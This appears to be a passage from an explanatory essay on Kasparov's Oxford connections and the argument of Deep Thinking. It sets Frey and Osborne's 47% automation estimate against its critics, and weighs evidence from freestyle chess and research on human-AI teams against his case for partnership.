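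Kasparov and Sandberg also differ on trust in automation. Kasparov told Cowen that people once feared lifts without operators, and must have feared autopilots too, but would now refuse to board a plane whose autopilot had failed. In his undated slides *Living with robots*, Sandberg uses autopilots as an example of "human dependency and faith in automation", alongside other ways AI can go wrong. Both may be right, because people can trust a system for good reasons and still become less able to take over when it fails.

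### The estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk

Frey and Osborne released *The Future of Employment* in September 2013, about three months before the December workshops. No record has been found of either man meeting Kasparov, so only their published views can be compared with his.

They wanted to know which American occupations computers might take over in the coming decades. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), they used O*NET, an American database of some 20,000 task descriptions and the skills each occupation requires. They covered 702 occupations, which employed 97% of the workforce.

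Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning experts labelled 70 of the 702 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then scored each occupation on nine measures of tasks that were difficult for computers, covering physical dexterity and awkward working spaces, creative work, and social skills such as negotiation. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the nine measures, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated.

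Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7, and those occupations employed 47% of workers. The figure depends on the cutoff they chose, because an occupation at 0.71 adds all its workers to the total and one at 0.69 adds none. It does not mean that 47% of workers will lose their jobs, or that the average worker has a 47% chance of losing one.

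The estimate has no firm date either. Frey and Osborne suggested that these jobs might become automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", but they were estimating what would be technically possible. Employers also consider what a machine costs compared with a worker, and laws or customers may prevent them from using one. Frey and Osborne didn't estimate how many new jobs would appear. Sandberg calls the figure widely cited and "misunderstood".

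The labels were also the experts' opinions. The classifier reproduced them well, but this shows only that it had learned the experts' judgement, including any mistakes they shared.

The main criticism concerns the use of whole occupations. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn pointed out that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures, while another spends half of it advising clients. Using survey data on individual workers' tasks, they estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

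The lower figure can mislead too. Counting tasks avoids assuming that an occupation disappears all at once, but it doesn't show how many people an employer will keep. If a machine takes over half of each person's tasks in an office of ten, none of the ten jobs is fully automatable, but five people may be able to do the remaining work.

Frey has not withdrawn the estimate. His biography on the website of INET Oxford, a university institute for economic research, was updated in 2026 and says that 47% of jobs are "exposed to automation", which is more cautious than much of the press coverage. It adds that he and Osborne returned to the study in 2024, after generative AI arrived, and argued that people still had the advantage in face-to-face communication and genuinely original creativity. These advantages are narrower than the obstacles to automation in the 2013 study, which included social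 and creative skills more generally. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, and the claim about creativity looks less secure than the one about communication.

### Kasparov and Frey on lost jobs

Kasparov and Frey disagreed about whose jobs were most at risk from automation. Kasparov said in 2016, and again to Cowen, that automation was now threatening the jobs of people with degrees. Frey and Osborne found that the jobs easiest to automate tended to be low-skilled and badly paid. Generative AI has since made Kasparov's view look better, because it can do much of the writing, programming and analysis that graduates are paid for.

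Frey was more specific than Kasparov about what would happen to displaced workers. Kasparov pointed out that drone operators and social media managers hadn't existed ten or fifteen years earlier, and he expected other new jobs that nobody could yet describe, but he didn't show that there would be enough of them. Frey thought many of the new jobs would demand high skills, so large numbers of people would have to retrain. He also expected demand to grow for in-person work such as nursing and fitness teaching, and he wanted more housing around the cities where technology was creating jobs.

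Frey and Kasparov were closer on history than their public statements suggest. Frey said that dismissing the threat of automation was "to get the history wrong", but he thought later generations had always ended up better off. Kasparov called automation a cycle, yet he wanted "safety cushions" for older factory workers who would struggle to adapt. Both wanted changes in education. Kasparov thought schools should teach pupils how to learn, since specific knowledge might be useless in ten years. Frey favoured small classes with essays and debates, to develop social skills and creativity.

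Kasparov and Frey disagreed more sharply about the politics of fear. Kasparov told Mols that when people become afraid of change, they open the door to politicians who promise to stop technological progress. Frey argued that robots had already replaced workers in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and that this went a long way towards explaining why Donald Trump won those states in 2016. If Frey is right, telling people to be more optimistic will do little, because many of them are reacting to losses they or their neighbours have already suffered, and would need work or compensation first.

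Frey later wrote about the slowing of innovation, the subject that had first brought Kasparov to Oxford. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), he argues that progress depends on a balance between decentralised innovation, which produces new ideas, and bureaucracy, which can spread them on a large scale. Kasparov had blamed the slowdown on a loss of nerve. On Frey's account, a country with many risk-takers could still stagnate if it had no organisations able to put their inventions into wide use.

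## What did Oxford contribute to Deep Thinking, and has its case for partnership held up?

Oxford seems to have given *Deep Thinking* little beyond audiences for arguments Kasparov already had. His central claim, that people and machines do best as partners, rests on a 2005 chess tournament, and he had published it by 2010. The claim was reasonable for chess at the time, but engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Experiments in other fields show that people with AI usually outperform people alone, but on average do worse than the better of the two working alone.

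### The book's links to Oxford

Kasparov wrote *Deep Thinking* with Mig Greengard, his longtime writing partner (Schaeffer, 2017, *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*). Most of it is a history of computer chess, with a detailed account of the Deep Blue rematch. Kasparov's page for the book says the last third is about "the bright future of our lives with intelligent machines", so anything he took from Oxford is most likely to be there.

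Some points from Kasparov's Oxford talks appear in accounts of *Deep Thinking*. In 2015 he quoted Ferrucci's remark that machines can ask questions without knowing which ones are important, and LifeClub's *Deep Thinking Summary and Review* includes the same point. In 2016 he said machines were coming for graduates, and Hanson quotes a similar line from the book, "Every profession will eventually feel this pressure." Hanson also reports that Kasparov repeated his 2015 point about bluffing in the book, although Libratus had disproved it before the book came out.

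There is no sign that any of this came from an Oxford researcher. The first point was Ferrucci's, and the other two appear to be Kasparov's own.

According to LifeClub's summary of the book, Kasparov also chatted with a robot called Artie at a robotics event in Oxford in September 2016. The story is plausible because the date fits the conference where he gave his keynote, but the summary is only second-hand evidence that the book includes it. Even if it does, the Oxford Brookes conference had no known link to the fellowship.

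Kasparov promised in a 2016 note that the book would describe the cooperation with FHI, but neither LifeClub nor Hanson mentions it. Hanson seemed likely to notice it, given his own ties to FHI, though a short newspaper review leaves out a great deal.

### What Kasparov had already written

Kasparov made most of his argument for partnership in February 2010, three years before the fellowship, in an essay for the New York Review of Books. In it, he recalled that he drew an advanced chess match with Topalov in 1998, a month after beating him 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

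The essay also contains the complaint about innovation that Kasparov later brought to Oxford. He called the modern world "technology-rich and innovation-poor" and thought chess programmers had settled for brute force because it won games and sold products. He was more careful about poker than he would be in 2015. He wrote that poker programs were already improving against strong players, even though bluffing might seem safe from computers.

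According to 33rd Square, Kasparov told his Oxford audience in the 2015 lecture that recent competitions had produced the best play by mixing human and machine strengths. He had published the same idea five years earlier.

### The formula and the 2005 tournament

Kasparov argued in the 2010 essay that "weak human + machine + better process" beats a strong computer alone and, "more remarkably", a strong human with a machine and a worse process. By process he means the way people direct the machines and combine their answers. He is therefore making two separate claims, that people add something to a strong machine and that skill in using machines matters more than skill at chess.

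He drew both from the first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, an online event in May and June 2005 whose entrants could use any help they liked. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), 48 entrants played in the qualifier. The top eleven then joined grandmasters and leading computer teams in an eight-round main event with 43 starters. The best eight advanced to four-game knockout matches, in which each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds a move.

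The team ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6½ out of 8, finishing a full point ahead of the field both times. In the final it beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong human partner as well as computers, by 2½–1½. Afterwards, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified ZackS as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1398, ordinary ratings for club players, and some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. They used three home computers, one of which belonged to Cramton's father.

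Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They first picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each then analysed different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they went through it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had learned how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. They also looked for cases where an engine stopped searching just before something important happened, a weakness that programmers call the horizon effect.

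Hydra, the chess supercomputer expected to win, entered in two versions and did badly. One played without human help, scored 3½ out of 8 and missed the knockout stage. The other had twice as many processors and people who could intervene, but scored only 4. Its team blamed new software installed two days before the event, so its score is poor evidence about what the people added.

### How much one tournament can show

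Calling the winners weak is misleading because their ratings measured how well they played without computers, which the tournament didn't test. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the same server and probably had more experience with this kind of chess than most entrants. The result supports Kasparov's claim that using engines is a skill of its own, but it doesn't show that people with little skill can win by following a good procedure.

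Preparation also mattered. The final had only one decisive game, and Stephen had tried out its opening in hundreds of engine games. On move 16, in a position listed as fine for Black in opening books, he played a pawn advance he had found in a correspondence game. But the pair also made decisions at the board. On move 23 they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first and moved the queen instead, because they thought this would disrupt Dobrov's plan.

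Luck can decide a match this short. If two teams are equally strong and draw half their games, each has about a 36% chance of winning a four-game match outright. ZackS had also won the qualifier and the main event, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole run. But nobody tested the same people and computers with a different method, which would be the direct way to find out how much the process contributed.

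Four days before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess player in the world was a grandmaster using a computer. If Dobrov had won the final, people would probably remember the event for that lesson instead.

### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers mostly liked the book's chess history but disagreed about its predictions. Hassabis (2017) wrote in Nature that the 1997 match had left him more in awe of the human brain than of the machine. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* said Kasparov's case for working alongside machines was becoming clearer with time, though it mistakenly placed the amateurs' victory among his advanced chess matches of the 1990s. Collins (2017), in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, found Kasparov's discussion of human and machine intelligence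 "relatively thin", but thought the history made the book worth reading.

Hanson, who criticized the predictions, also noted that Kasparov saw nothing special about chess as a metaphor for other activities. Yet Kasparov told Mols he was sure his formula was valid "in all fields of human-machine cooperation", which is hard to reconcile with that view. If most mental work isn't much like chess, a chess tournament can suggest that the formula works in other fields but can't establish it.

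### What Kasparov said about engines in 2017

In the interview recorded on 29 April 2017, Cowen asked whether a person with a set of programs was still better than the strongest program alone. "There's no doubt about it," Kasparov replied, but he added that it depended on the operator and that he wasn't a very good one. He said he would "probably bet on the human plus machine" against Rybka Cluster, Cowen's example of a strong computer. But Rybka had not been the leading engine for years, so this was an easier test than the one Cowen first posed.

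A month later, Kasparov sounded quite different in *We don't need to lose out to machines* (O'Neill, 2017), a New Scientist interview published on 31 May. Asked about the broader lessons of his defeat, he said that for nearly any discrete task, including chess, "machines will inevitably outstrip even human-plus-machine".

The two answers are compatible if the first was about 2017 and the second about the future. Collins found the same prediction in the book, where Kasparov says software and hardware will improve until the human partner adds nothing. Kasparov was therefore defending partnership in chess as a temporary stage, although "all fields" suggests something more permanent.

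### Later evidence from chess

Even in the heyday of freestyle chess, the teams were not clearly better than the engines. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared games from all eight PAL/CSS events, held between 2005 and 2008, with games that engines had played alone. He evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines'. Many of the engine games allowed more thinking time, which may account for some of the difference.

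Results from 2007 were also mixed. A 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifier for the sixth event (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it finished only sixth in the final. A team led by Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of Rybka, won the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). People could still make a difference at that point, especially if they knew how an engine worked internally.

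The claim about which skills matter has better support. Krakowski and colleagues (2023) followed 112 players through conventional, centaur and engine-only tournaments up to 2017. In conventional chess, a player rated about 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur chess, a higher rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning, although it slightly reduced the chance of losing. Kasparov's advantage over Topalov similarly disappeared in their 1998 centaur match.

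Draws also became more common as machines took over more of the play. They made up 39% of the conventional games, 54% of the centaur games and 77% of the engine games. The trend has gone furthest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. Jon Edwards, who describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a win. Edwards could once find ideas that engines missed, but he thinks the newer neural-network engines have left people very little to add.

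Neither Edwards nor Krakowski and colleagues compare a team directly with the best engine alone, so they can't show that the human partner does harm. But if human judgement still added much, the best human partners should win some of these games. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) explain in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that human judgement might even hurt, because a person working with a much stronger engine has far more chances to spoil a move than to improve it. People may still be useful in choosing and tuning the engines.

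Such teams may have unused potential. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) simulated them by combining Leela, a strong engine that taught itself chess, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. He found that the pair could in principle outperform either member. But to benefit, a team has to recognise the positions in which the weaker partner is right, which is hard for a person when the engine sees much further.

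### Experiments outside chess

Kasparov's claim combines two comparisons that researchers now measure separately. Ciancarini and Pareschi define augmentation as how much better a person and an AI perform together than the person does alone, and synergy as how much better they perform together than whichever of them is better alone. Kasparov's claim that partners outdo either alone requires synergy. If a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, an AI 80%, and the two together 75%, the AI has helped the doctor, but patients would do better with the AI alone.

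The largest body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who in *AutoAnalysis* combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. On average, teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which is called augmentation. But they did not achieve synergy, which would mean outperforming both the person and the AI working alone. They fell short of the better of those two by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

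The second comparison uses only 171 of the results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The studies also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the researchers had found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies, mostly of older kinds of AI.

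That earlier analysis helps explain why chess changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts its finding that when the person was better at the task than the AI, teams outperformed both members working alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One reason is that people don't always follow good advice. In a 2023 study, AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more teams will do worse than the AI alone, unless someone finds better ways to combine their judgements.

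Kasparov's emphasis on process has held up better. Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, but this finding was exploratory and doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the greater synergy.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that directly tested the effect of process. In it, 69 participants played a game about how much stock to order. Each played under three arrangements, randomly assigned to three sets of real sales data, and scores were a standardised measure of profit. An AI system that combined a language model with a conventional ordering formula scored 0.482 on its own. When participants saw its recommendation and reasoning and then made the final decision, the average score was 0.534, about 11% higher. When the AI made the decisions and participants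 could only give it general guidance every few rounds, the average was 0.464, lower than the AI scored alone.

This is synergy, and it disappeared when the researchers changed how people and AI shared the work. The participants helped most when the AI got the situation wrong, for instance when it missed that an order had been lost. But Baek and colleagues tested their methods with fast, lightweight models such as Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model might catch such mistakes itself, and the advantage could then disappear, as it did in chess.

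### Where Kasparov drew the line

Kasparov responded to ever stronger machines by moving the human role to a higher level. He told Cowen that machines could eventually do better at everything people know how to do, but that there were still many new things "that only we can reveal". In a September Fortune article, Kasparov (2017) wrote that people had to keep thinking up new directions for AI to explore, "a job that can never be done by a machine". The shepherds he described to SiliconANGLE the following year fit this kind of partnership, in which people supervise machines more than they play alongside them.

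Google DeepMind's programmers still worked in roughly this way in October 2026. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* from that month. This supports Kasparov's view that people remain useful after machines take over most of a task. However, the figure doesn't measure how much people contributed, since steering could mean anything from designing a feature to correcting one line.

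Mathematics is a harder case for Kasparov. In *New Math from OpenAI*, also from October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased OpenAI model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372. Nobody knows in advance how to solve an open problem, so these results are among the new things that Kasparov thought only people could reveal. People still chose the problems, so the results don't test his claim about finding new directions.
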